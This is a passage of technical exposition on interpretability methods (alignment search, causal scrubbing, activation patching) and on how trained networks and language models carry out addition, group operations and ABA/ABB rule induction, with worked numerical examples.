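The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. When p and q are both true, the units have values of 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to 1.88. For any other input the total is too low, so the network's output is always correct.

Suppose a researcher thinks h₁ holds p. Her base input has p false and q true, and her source input has both true. If she is right, copying h₁ from the source should change the answer to "true". But the copy gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network still answers "false".

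The numbers 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20°, so the network has simply rotated its input by 20°. Rotating the activations back recovers p, because 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ = p. The researcher should therefore swap this combination instead of h₁. In general, if the columns of a matrix R are perpendicular directions of length 1, she can swap the subspace they span by computing

h′ = h_base + RRᵀ(h_source − h_base)

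The intervention replaces the part of the base activations that lies along the directions in R and leaves the rest unchanged. In the example, R is the single direction (0.94, 0.34). The base activations change from (−0.34, 0.94) to (0.60, 1.28), and the network outputs "true".

In a large network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so *distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns it. The researcher freezes the network's weights and starts with an arbitrary rotation. She swaps the values along the chosen directions between pairs of inputs and compares the network's answers with the algorithm's. Gradient descent, the step-by-step method also used to train networks, then adjusts the rotation to make the answers agree more often.

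Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a network that received four objects and had to decide whether the first two were related in the same way as the last two. The correct answer is "true" for A, A, B, B, where both pairs match, and for A, B, C, D, where neither does, but "false" for A, B, C, C. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. DAS found directions in the first hidden layer that gave this algorithm an IIA of 100%, where chance was 50%. The best groups of individual units found by brute-force search reached only 60%. A rival algorithm that stored the identity of the first object stayed close to chance.

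These scores are less impressive than scores on new swaps would be, because DAS had learned the rotation from the same swaps. Geiger and colleagues checked whether DAS could also get high scores from a network with random weights. It couldn't when the hidden layer was small, but when the layer was far larger than the 16 numbers in the input, the score rose above chance even though the network had learned nothing. Judging a high score therefore requires taking the size of the search into account.

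A researcher also can't tell from a perfect score whether a state holds a relation between values or the values themselves. In the three-digit example, a state that stored a and b separately would pass every test for a + b, because copying both digits has the same effect on the answer as copying their sum. To check, she can look for a smaller subspace inside the one she has found and try to swap a alone.

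Geiger and colleagues did this with both of their networks. In the network that compared pairs, they couldn't find the first object's identity in the subspace for "the first two objects match", where the score was 51%. The network had computed whether the objects matched and left out which objects they were.

Their other network was a BERT model that compared sentences differing in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace that appeared to hold whether one word entailed the other, with an IIA of 100%. But a second search inside that subspace showed that it split almost perfectly into one part for each word. This search scored 97% or 98%, depending on the subspace's size. BERT had only stored the two words together at that point, and worked out how they were related later. Without the second search, the researchers would have concluded that BERT had already worked out the relation.

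### Testing a whole explanation at once

A successful swap of h₁ shows that h₁ affects the answer as S should, but it doesn't rule out that h₂ also affects the answer. Lawrence Chan and colleagues at the AI safety group Redwood Research proposed *causal scrubbing* in 2022 to test an explanation as a whole. The researcher replaces every activation with one from a different input, so long as the explanation implies that the replacement shouldn't matter, and then measures how much of the network's performance remains.

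For the two-step explanation with the digits 1, 2 and 3, she could make these replacements:

- h₁ from the input 0, 3 and 8, because its first two digits also add up to 3
- h₃ from the input 7, 7 and 3, because its third digit is also 3
- h₂ from any input at all, such as 9, 9 and 9, because h₂ shouldn't matter

The two-step network still outputs 3 + 3 = 6. The one-step network outputs 27, so the explanation is wrong for that network.

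Interchange interventions test whether a network's behaviour changes in a predicted way, whereas causal scrubbing tests whether it stays the same when details that are supposed to be irrelevant are replaced. Scrubbing is therefore good at finding what an explanation has left out, but it favours explanations with little content. If someone claims only that every detail of every activation matters, nothing is replaced and the explanation passes perfectly.

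### When no single algorithm fits

Trained networks rarely divide as neatly as the two-step network does. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which it learned to do perfectly. They then used DAS on each of its 12 layers to look for the three separate numbers, the sums of two numbers, and the total.

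Up to the fourth layer of GPT-2, researchers could swap each of the three numbers separately. By the eleventh, the model had combined all three, and they could swap only the total. In the layers between, neither the separate numbers nor any partial sum fitted perfectly. The sum of the first two numbers fitted better than the other two partial sums, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right and has not reached the third number when it processes the second.

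The total itself scored 100% at every layer, but a perfect score does not require the network to have added anything yet. If a state carries everything that affects the answer, copying it makes the network give the source's answer. Pîslar and colleagues call this the *trivial* model because it gives no information about the steps in between.

The network may be at different stages of the calculation for different inputs, so a combined algorithm uses different algorithms for different inputs. For example, it might start by adding the first two numbers when the first is at most 3, and the last two when the first is 4, 5 or 6. For larger first numbers, it might use the trivial model, which makes no claim about partial sums.

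To build such combinations, Pîslar and colleagues recorded which swaps succeeded for each algorithm. They then gave each algorithm as many inputs as possible while keeping its accuracy above a chosen level. They defined an explanation's *strength* as the share of inputs not left to the trivial model. Strength trades off against accuracy, because a stronger explanation has more chances to be wrong. In a second task, GPT-2 evaluated 64 short logical expressions. When every swap had to succeed, the single algorithms the researchers compared explained at most half of the inputs, while combinations explained 75% in one case and 88% in another.

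Combining algorithms is sensible when a model doesn't do the same thing every time, but it also makes an explanation easier to fit. The researchers grouped the inputs according to which swaps had worked, and measured accuracy within each group. If two algorithms share 1,000 inputs equally, about half of the possible swaps are between inputs in different groups, and these don't count towards the score. A division such as "first number at most 3" would be convincing if it also held for new inputs. If the inputs in a group have nothing in common except that the swaps between them worked, the group is closer to a table of results than to a rule.

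### What a score of 70% can mean

Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an explanation that succeeds on 70% of swaps is mostly right or completely misleading, and it could be either. If a network holds a + b for 84% of inputs and does something else for the rest, the explanation is correct for most inputs. But a swap works only when both the base and the source are among the 84%, which happens about 70% of the time (0.84 × 0.84 ≈ 0.71).

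Now suppose that a network only has to say whether the three digits add up to at least 14, which is true of exactly half of the 1,000 inputs. A researcher tests whether one of its states holds a + b. The score depends on what the state really holds, and on whether the network outputs the total or just "yes" or "no":

| What the state really holds | IIA for a + b, output is the total | IIA for a + b, output is yes or no |
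|---|---|---|
| a + b | 100% | 100% |
| b alone | 10% | 73% |
| b + c | 6.7% | 61% |
| Nothing the network uses | 6.7% | 61% |

A state that holds only b still scores 73% on the yes-or-no task, because the wrong sum often falls on the same side of 14 as the right one. Even a state with no effect scores 61%, which a researcher who assumed that chance was 50% would mistake for weak support. The baseline should instead be the score an unused state would get on the same set of swaps, either calculated or measured.

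A score of 73% therefore shows that the state has some connection with the answer, since an unused state would score 61%. It doesn't show that the network follows the rule 73% of the time or that the rule is 73% correct. The failures are more informative than the score. If the state holds only b, the swap never fails when a is the same in both inputs, which would suggest that the state ignores a. If the network uses the rule for only some inputs, the failures will involve the other inputs, whatever the digits in the swap.

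A score of 100% can also mean little if the researcher chooses the swaps badly. Suppose every source input is like 4, 5 and 6, with all three digits higher than in the base input by the same amount. A network that holds b + c will then score 100% on a test for a + b. Before running the test, the researcher should work out what each rival algorithm predicts and include plenty of swaps on which they disagree. On the yes-or-no task, a + b and b + c predict different answers for 39% of swaps. If she uses only those swaps, a state that holds a + b scores 100% and one that holds b + c scores zero.

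A researcher can choose swaps that distinguish her proposed rule from a rival only if she has thought of that rival. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) describes six hand-written transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and check the result, and the other two look for duplicates by counting. A researcher who had thought only of sorting would have no reason to include swaps that could reveal the counting.

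## Arithmetic in trained networks, by one algorithm or many heuristics

Arithmetic has exact rules, so researchers can predict what a network that followed them would do. Small networks trained only on arithmetic are also simple enough to analyse almost completely. Language models are much harder to analyse, and the mechanisms researchers have found in them look less like a single algorithm.

### Adding angles

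Modular addition wraps round, as hours do on a clock. Modulo 7, the numbers run from 0 to 6, and 5 + 4 makes 2, the remainder after dividing 9 by 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. They concluded that the transformer turns numbers into angles and adds the angles.

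For a modulus p, the network gives the number a the angle 2πka/p, where k is a whole number called the *frequency*. With p = 7 and k = 1, each number is a seventh of a turn (about 51.4°) further round a circle than the one before, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. These angles add up to 462.9°, which is a full turn plus 102.9°, the angle for 2.

The network stores each angle as its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle. It combines the two points using the identities

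cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B
sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

The point for 5 is (−0.22, −0.97) and the point for 4 is (−0.90, −0.43). The identities give (−0.22, 0.97), which is the point for 2. The network then scores each possible answer c by adding up

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

over a few frequencies. This cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, two frequencies give these scores:

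| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With k = 1 alone, 1 and 3 score fairly close to the right answer. With k = 2 alone, the runners-up are 5 and 6. Adding the two sets of scores raises the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

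### Testing the angles

The formula above, with a suitable weight for each of the five frequencies, explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. This shows only that the formula describes the scores, so Nanda and colleagues also changed the network and measured its *loss*, which is near zero when the network gives the right answer a probability near 1. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly. Removing everything except those five frequencies lowered it by 70%, so the parts the formula left out were slightly harming the network's performance.

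The hidden layer gave a similar result. Ten directions in its activations, two for each frequency, carried the cosine and sine of the sum. Keeping only those directions halved the loss, while removing only those directions raised it from less than a millionth to 5.27, worse than guessing at random.

They also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 hidden units with values from formulas, each built from the sines and cosines of a single frequency. The loss rose by only 3%, and the accuracy didn't change. This is better evidence than removing a part provides, because a formula has to give a suitable value for every pair of numbers.

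Each frequency contributes to every sum, so the network has five parallel copies of the kind of causal common factor that Davies required. An experimenter could test this further by rotating the stored points. In the worked example, rotating the first point, (−0.22, 0.97), by a seventh of a turn gives (−0.90, 0.43), the point for 3. She would also have to rotate the point for k = 2 by two-sevenths of a turn. The same rotations should raise every other answer by one. If she rotated only the first point, 2 would still score higher than 3 (1.62 to 0.78), and she might wrongly conclude that the first point didn't hold the sum.

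### From memorising to generalising

The network soon memorised every training pair but did badly on new pairs. Its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 *epochs*, or passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*.

To see what was happening in the meantime, Nanda and colleagues took versions of the network from throughout its training. They measured how well each would do with only the five frequencies, and how well it would do on the training pairs without them. They found three phases:

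1. *Memorisation* (up to epoch 1,400). The network learned the training pairs without using the five frequencies.
2. *Circuit formation* (epochs 1,400 to 9,400). Its answers to the training pairs came to depend on the frequencies, but it still did badly on new pairs.
3. *Cleanup* (epochs 9,400 to 14,000). The memorised answers faded, and accuracy on new pairs shot up.

Training included *weight decay*, which steadily shrinks the weights. Adding angles takes smaller weights than memorising thousands of answers, so weight decay favoured the general method. The networks didn't grok without weight decay or something similar. The delay disappeared when there were enough training pairs.

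In the middle phase, a mechanism for modular addition was already helping to produce the answers to the training pairs, but the network still got most new pairs wrong because what it had memorised interfered. A network can therefore contain a mechanism that implements a rule before its behaviour follows that rule, so its outputs alone may not reveal the mechanism.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proposes that only two families of circuits, memorising and generalising, matter for the loss in modular addition. Even if that is right, there may be several ways to generalise.

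### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found networks that place numbers on circles but combine them differently. The paper calls the procedure above the *clock* and the new one the *pizza*. The pizza takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points. For 5 + 4, which equals 2 modulo 7, the midpoint is (−0.56, −0.70). The midpoints for 1 + 1, 0 + 2 and 3 + 6, which also equal 2, lie on the same line through the centre of the circle. Every answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the line nearest the midpoint.

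The clock has to multiply cosines and sines, and attention heads can help with that. The pizza only has to average two points and take absolute values, which is easy for ordinary hidden units. Its weakness is that the lines all meet at the centre. The points for 3 and 6 are nearly opposite each other, so their midpoint is close to the centre and a small error could put it on the wrong line. The pizza's scores are therefore the clock's scores multiplied by

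|cos(πk(a − b)/p)|

With k = 1, this factor is 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 3 + 6.

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers trained to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one that gave every position the same fixed attention. In the fixed-attention network, the score for the right answer depended heavily on the difference between the two numbers, as the pizza procedure predicts. In the ordinary network, it hardly did. When the researchers reduced the fixed-attention network to one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula about 75%. In other networks, as they moved the attention from fixed to ordinary, the main procedure switched quite sharply from pizza to clock.

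A single circle is unreliable in a pizza network. One such network got 32.8% of sums right with its main circle alone and 91.4% with three circles. The circles fail on different pairs of numbers, so combining them corrects many of the errors. Each circle is a heuristic in the sense that it works for part of the domain, but it also contributes to every sum, even if sometimes very little.

Swapping states between runs might not distinguish the two procedures, because copying everything the hidden layer receives makes either network give the source run's answer. A researcher has to look at the scores or the intermediate steps to conclude that a network adds angles.

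Networks trained on modular addition often arrange numbers in circles, but we can't assume that any particular network does. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle "a robust empirical regularity" across studies of modular addition. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), even an image-generating network used trigonometric identities to add numbers it received as pictures. But only 34% of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer transformers passed their strict test for circular arrangements, and no more than 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and the researchers left the detailed analysis of these for later.

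### A dispute about shuffles

Modular addition is one of a family of tasks that combine two operations from a mathematical *group*. A group is a set of operations in which doing one after another always has the same effect as a single operation in the set, and every operation has one in the set that undoes it. The turns of a clock hand form a group, and so do the 120 ways to shuffle five cards. A network can learn to take two shuffles and name the single shuffle that has the same effect.

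Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that networks do this by a generalised version of the clock. The network gives each shuffle a matrix, chosen so that multiplying the matrices for two shuffles gives the matrix for their combined effect. It then scores each answer c by the sum of the diagonal entries of

M(a) M(b) M(c)⁻¹

which is highest when c is right. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and this sum is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), or twice the cosine in the worked example. In the network that they studied most closely, removing the part of the hidden layer that matched the main product matrix raised the loss from about two millionths to 7.55.

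Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same type of network on the same task but found no evidence of matrix multiplication, apart from a single number that indicates whether a shuffle is odd or even. In their account, most hidden units respond to simpler facts, such as whether a certain card ends up in a certain place.

For example, a unit can check whether card 5 ends up in place 1 by assigning the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five places. It adds two inputs. The first is the number assigned to the place where the first shuffle puts card 5. The second is *minus* the number assigned to the place whose card the second shuffle moves to place 1. If the first shuffle puts card 5 in place 2, and the second moves the card in place 2 to place 1, the sum is 2 − 2 = 0, and card 5 ends up in place 1. If the second shuffle instead moves the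 card in place 4 to place 1, the sum is 2 + 2 = 4, and card 5 ends up somewhere else. Checks like this for all five cards and all five places are enough to identify any shuffle. The set of shuffles that put a given card in a given place is a *coset*, which gives the account its name.

The hidden units in these networks output zero for any negative input, so a single unit gives the same output when card 5 is in place 1 as in half of the cases where it isn't. Stander and colleagues therefore predicted that the network would do better if each unit output the absolute value of its input. They tried this on 128 networks, and the average loss fell from about two millionths to less than a trillionth. Reversing the sign of what the units received from one shuffle brought accuracy down to 0%, but reversing both signs changed nothing, as the account also predicts.

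The matrix account gives no reason to expect the improvement. Chughtai and colleagues' ablations can't show whether the network uses matrices or cosets, because units that respond to cosets occupy the same directions as the matrices would. Removing those directions would ruin the answers in either case. Stander and colleagues also showed that counting shared cosets produces scores that correlate with the matrix formula, so a good fit between the formula and the scores doesn't show which one the network uses either.

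Even the coset account seems incomplete. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) tried to turn each explanation into a proof that a trained network reaches a certain accuracy. If a unit responds identically to every shuffle in a coset, the proof needs to check only one shuffle per coset. But the units' behaviour varied in ways the coset account didn't cover, and once the proof allowed for the worst case, it guaranteed nothing. A third account, based on sets of vectors that the group's matrices rearrange among themselves, gave useful guarantees for most of the trained networks.

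*Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), which uses the same set-up, argues that a network can get new pairs of shuffles right only by learning the rule for combining them. This is a fair argument against a memorised table, but it doesn't show which mechanism implements the rule, because all three accounts describe ways of getting new pairs right.

### One abstract algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm, which also resembles the coset account. They base this algorithm on the Chinese remainder theorem, which gives the conditions under which a number's remainders are enough to identify it. For example, a number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5 must be 14.

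A prime modulus such as 7 has no smaller factors to divide by, but a network can use groups of neighbours instead. On the circle for k = 1, the neighbours of 2 are 1 and 3. On the circle for k = 2, the order is 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, so the neighbours of 2 are 5 and 6. If one set of units narrows the answer to 1, 2 or 3 and another narrows it to 5, 2 or 6, only 2 is left. McCracken and colleagues call such groups *approximate cosets*.

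Their theory predicts that the number of frequencies needed for a clear lead grows only logarithmically with the modulus, and their counts from trained networks closely matched this prediction. They also replaced the first layer's units with simple waves in networks with one to four layers, usually without losing accuracy. The later layers of transformers required more complicated waves.

They compare the algorithm to a method for searching a network of points, which one programmer may implement with a linked list and another with a queue. So whether the clock and the pizza are the same depends partly on how detailed the description is. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) also finds them closely related, because the pizza's midpoints form a flattened version of a doughnut-shaped surface that other networks use.

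The abstract algorithm does more than redescribe correct answers, since a memorised table has no units that narrow down the answer in this way. But it predicts less than the detailed accounts do. For example, the pizza algorithm predicts lower scores for 3 + 6 than for 5 + 4, and the abstract algorithm doesn't. Its extension to all groups is still a conjecture. McCracken and colleagues tested modular addition themselves, relied on Stander and colleagues for shuffles, and did not examine the groups in between.

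### A bag of heuristics

A language model learns to add from ordinary text, and the same weights must also handle every other subject. The studies below examined models released between 2021 and 2024, so their results may not hold for the models of 2026.

Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), studied GPT-J (2021), Pythia-6.9B (2023) and two sizes of Llama 3 (2024). They gave each model short problems with two numbers and one operation, and used activation patching to find the parts that affected the answer. A few attention heads moved the numbers and the operation to the last position, where MLP layers in the middle and later parts of the model computed the answer. In the smaller Llama 3, about 200 hidden units per layer, or roughly 1.5%, were enough for most of this computation.

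Many of these units responded to a simple pattern, such as the first number being in a certain range or the answer leaving a certain remainder when divided by a given number. Each active unit raised the scores of the answers that fit its pattern. The team called the collection a "bag of heuristics". When they disabled the units for one heuristic, accuracy fell more on the problems that heuristic covered than on others. In versions of Pythia saved during training, the heuristics were already the main source of correct answers early on, so the model did not suddenly switch methods as the small networks did.

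For example, suppose one idealised unit is active whenever the answer is between 90 and 99, and another whenever the answer ends in 5. Of the 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, the first unit covers 955 and the second covers 1,000. The only answer that fits both is 95, and 96 pairs add up to 95. Together, the two units can therefore handle 96 sums that would need 96 separate entries in a table.

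Damaging such a unit would affect far more sums than damaging one cell of a table, but far fewer than a worn counting wheel would. By Davies's test, each unit is a common factor only for the sums it covers, not for addition as a whole. Still, a unit can't respond to answers between 90 and 99 unless something has already combined the two numbers, at least roughly. The heuristics describe how the model gets from that combination to an answer, but not whether each unit combines the numbers in its own way or all of them depend on one shared sum.

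### Trigonometry in language models

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B (2024) add numbers from 0 to 99. All three models seemed to represent a number as a point on a *helix*, a curve that circles as it rises. Larger numbers sit higher on the helix, which combines circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers.

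For 36 + 59, the circle that repeats every 10 puts 36 at 216° and 59 at 324°. These add up to 540°, or 180° after subtracting a full turn, which is the angle for every number that ends in 5. On the circle that repeats every 100, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, which add up to 342°, the angle for 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that the models use the clock procedure to combine the helix points for the two numbers into the point for their sum, and read the answer from that point.

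To test this, they fitted a helix to a model's activations for a number and replaced the real activations with the fitted values. The helix preserved the model's answers better than other fits with the same number of parameters, such as polynomials. This is good evidence that the models use the helix to represent numbers. The evidence that the models add by the clock procedure is weaker, because the researchers couldn't work out exactly how the MLP layers combine two helix points into one.

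Both studies examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and their conclusions conflict less than their titles suggest. A unit that is active for answers ending in 5 repeats every 10 numbers, so it could take its input from the helix's ten-number circle. A unit for answers between 90 and 99 could use the height and the larger circle. If the units work this way, the bag of heuristics is how the model reads out a sum it has already computed. To test this, an experimenter could move the point for the sum one step around every circle, raise its height to match, and check whether the heuristic units for the next answer become active. If this worked for all sums, the heuristics would share one mechanism.

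### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, examines in detail how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in 2024, answered 36 + 59. The researchers built a substitute for the model's MLP layers out of *features*, units trained to respond to more recognisable things than the original units do. They then traced which features affected which others as the model worked out the sum.

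They found two routes to the answer. One used rough values of the two numbers to estimate the sum as about 92. The other used only the last digits. A feature that was active when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9 led to answers ending in 5. The model answered 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method is correct and gives 95, but the researchers found no step for carrying the 1 when they traced the model's computation. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but learned to add in whatever way helped it predict the next token.

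When the model answers a sum at once, without written working, it seems to meet only some of Quine's conditions for being guided by a rule. It can state the rule, but the rule it states doesn't seem to have caused the answer. If a user asks the model to write out the school method step by step, however, the carried 1 appears in the text, and later tokens can depend on it.

Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that their tracing method captures only part of a model's computation, even on short prompts, so it might have missed a carrying step. The evidence for what they did find is stronger than the evidence that no carrying step exists. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active outside written sums, for example when the model had to work out the year a journal volume appeared. That would be hard to explain if the model had simply memorised the text "36 + 59 = 95".

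### When a set of heuristics is a rule

Suppose a machine has ten units for the last digit of a sum and twenty for the range of ten it falls in, from 0–9 up to 190–199. If each unit responds exactly when it should, these 30 units correctly add all 10,000 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99. The number of units is a poor reason to deny that the machine uses a rule. But, as with the adding table, correct answers alone don't show that it uses one.

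Davies's evidence from revision helps distinguish one rule from many. Suppose someone wants every answer to be one higher. In Nanda and colleagues' network, she could change all 12,769 sums by rotating one point for each of the five frequencies. In the machine with 30 units, the number of changes depends on what the units respond to. If they all read the sum from one shared state, changing that state is enough to make them give the new answers. If each unit has its own connections to the two numbers, she has to adjust all 30. The machine with the shared state has a tacit rule for addition, and its heuristics are part of how it turns the sum into an output, while the machine with separate connections has 30 smaller rules whose combined effect fits addition. The helix is some evidence that GPT-J and Pythia are more like the machine with the shared state, but nobody can be sure until someone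 has shown how they compute the sum.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's route for last digits looks more like a table. Of the 10,000 sums, 200 have one number ending in 6 and the other in 9. Changing the feature for 6 and 9 so that it leads to answers ending in 4 should change those 200 answers and leave the rest the same. The model could still be using a rule, because children who learn the school method also memorise the sums of single digits. A child who believes that 6 + 9 is 14 will get many sums wrong while carrying correctly in all of them. The mechanism her sums share is the carrying procedure, which works on any digits. In the model, the shared mechanism would have to be the step that combines the estimated size with the last digit, and tracing 36 + 59 doesn't show whether other sums use the same step.

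## Abstract variables and rule induction in language models

Sums reuse the same ten digits, so a network can get many of them right by storing facts about those digits. It is much harder to follow a rule such as "repeat the first item" this way, because the rule applies to any items, including new combinations. Researchers have used such rules to test whether networks can learn something more general than stored cases.

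### Operations over variables

In *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of *The Algebraic Mind*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2001) treated a rule as an *operation over variables*. A program that calculates the cost of an order multiplies one variable, the price of an item, by another, the number ordered. Similarly, "add -ing to the stem" applies to any verb, including invented ones. Such an operation treats all values alike, familiar or not, so looking up an answer in a table doesn't count as applying a rule.

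Marcus focused on functions such as copying, where each input has a different output, so nobody can have memorised the answer for a new input. He showed people four examples of copying (1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000) and asked what the output for 1111 should be. They answered 1111. He also trained a small multilayer network by backpropagation to copy four-digit numbers, using only examples ending in 0. Given 1111, it usually produced 1110.

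The equations of backpropagation explain the error. Each digit had its own input unit and its own output unit, and training changes a weight as follows:

change in weight = learning rate × error signal × activation of the sending unit

The input unit for the last digit was always at 0, so the weights leaving it never changed, and the last output unit learned to stay at 0. The other output units learned to copy, but this didn't help the last one, because the weights into each output unit depend only on that unit's errors. Marcus called this *training independence*. The network could copy new numbers inside its *training space* (here, numbers ending in 0) but not numbers outside it.

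Experience with the last digit in another task didn't help either. Marcus trained a network to swap the 1s and 0s in all 16 numbers when a switch was off, and to copy numbers ending in 0 when the switch was on. It still failed to copy 1111.

He accepted that networks can embody rules. A single input unit joined to a single output unit by a weight of 1 copies any number, and with a weight of 2 it doubles any number. He objected to how larger networks learn, since backpropagation does not favour weights that treat every digit alike. He also granted that 1110 is a mathematically reasonable answer, because the training data contain no 1 in the last place.

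People generalise in this way from infancy. In 1999 Marcus and his colleagues played seven-month-old infants two minutes of three-syllable "sentences". Some infants heard an ABA pattern, such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li", and others heard an ABB pattern. The infants then heard sentences made of new syllables, and they looked longer towards the speaker when a sentence broke the pattern they had heard, as "wo fe fe" did for the ABA group. A standard recurrent network with one unit per word could not predict how the new sentences would end, because each new word used an untrained unit.

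### ABA and ABB in Llama 3

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested the same two patterns on Llama3-70B, an openly available language model from 2024. Each prompt contained two complete examples and an unfinished third. With everyday words in place of the random tokens they used, an ABA prompt might be

cup hat cup / dog pen dog / key sun

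and the right answer is "key". If the examples were "cup hat hat" and "dog pen pen", the right answer would be "sun". The model got 95% of 2,000 prompts right. Because the tokens were random and no two examples shared any, associations between particular words were no help.

Yang and colleagues proposed that the model does this in three stages, each carried out by a different set of attention heads:

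1. *Symbol abstraction heads*, in early layers, compare the third word of each example with the two before it. In "cup hat cup" the match is in first place. The heads bring back that place and not the word itself, which marks the third word as an A.
2. *Symbolic induction heads*, in middle layers, work at the end of the prompt. They bring in the marks on the third words of the examples. Both are A, so the heads predict that another A comes next.
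3. *Retrieval heads*, in later layers, find which word in the unfinished example is the A and bring back "key".

To test the first two stages, the researchers used activation patching with pairs of prompts like these:

| Prompt | Pattern | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| cup hat cup / dog pen dog / key sun | ABA | key |
| hat cup cup / pen dog dog / sun key | ABB | key |

The examples in both prompts have the same third words, but these words are As in the upper prompt and Bs in the lower one. Suppose the researcher copies a head's output at those words from the lower prompt into the upper one. If the head carries only the words "cup" and "dog", nothing should change. If it carries the mark B, the model should now treat the upper prompt as ABB and answer "sun". This is a strong prediction because "sun" is not the right answer to either prompt.

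They measured the effect with *logits*, the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens:

effect = (logit of "sun" − logit of "key") after the patch − (logit of "sun" − logit of "key") before it

If "key" leads by 6 before the patch and "sun" leads by 2 after it, the effect is 2 − (−6) = 8. In early layers, the effect was largely concentrated at the third words of the examples. In middle layers, it was concentrated at the end of the prompt. Both results fit the proposed stages.

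In the test for retrieval heads, the two prompts followed the same pattern but had their last two words in opposite orders. In both, the next word should be an A, which is "key" in one prompt and "sun" in the other. Patching changed the answer mainly when applied to later layers, again at the end of the prompt. In each test, only a few heads had much effect.

The researchers also recorded where the heads attended, averaging over 1,378 prompts for each pattern, and compared the heads' outputs on prompts where the same word played different roles:

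| Heads | Attend from | Attend to | Outputs are similar when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | third word of each example | first word for ABA, second for ABB | the role is the same |
| Symbolic induction | end of the prompt | third word of each example | the role is the same |
| Retrieval | end of the prompt | first word of the unfinished example for ABA, second for ABB | the word is the same |

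Finally, they removed heads of one kind at a time. Removing the highest-scoring heads quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. When they instead removed the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers, they had to remove almost all of them to get the same result.

The patching is the best of this evidence because it tests a prediction that the model will give a particular wrong answer, and there is an explanation for why it should. The removals show that the model needs these heads, but it may need some of them for every task that involves continuing a series of examples. The patching experiments used only 20 prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly, so they don't show what happens on prompts it gets wrong.

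The outputs of the symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads depended mostly on the role but partly on the word, so the marks were not perfectly abstract. Yang and colleagues concluded that the model probably implements an approximate version of the three stages. They suggested that this might explain why language models reason better about some subjects than others, even when the logic is the same.

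### Swapping roles in networks trained from scratch

Llama's developers trained it on a huge mixture of text, which makes it hard to tell what produced these heads. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained their own networks from random weights on a shorter task. Each prompt had one example and two more words, such as "cup hat cup key sun". Most of the networks were transformers the size of GPT-2 small, and the one they analysed first developed three symbol abstraction heads in an early layer.

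To test whether a network relied on roles, Li and Webb averaged its activations at the third word over 1,000 ABA prompts, which gives a vector e_A, and over 1,000 ABB prompts, which gives e_B. Both sets used the same words, so the difference between the averages should reflect only the role. They then took a new ABA prompt and changed the activation at its third word, in every layer at once:

new activation = old activation − e_A + e_B

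For an ABB prompt they did the reverse. The *flip rate* is the share of prompts for which the network then gives the answer the opposite rule requires. If the swap merely disrupted the network, the network might still choose the other of the last two words about half the time, so a rate near 100% is much stronger evidence than one near 50%.

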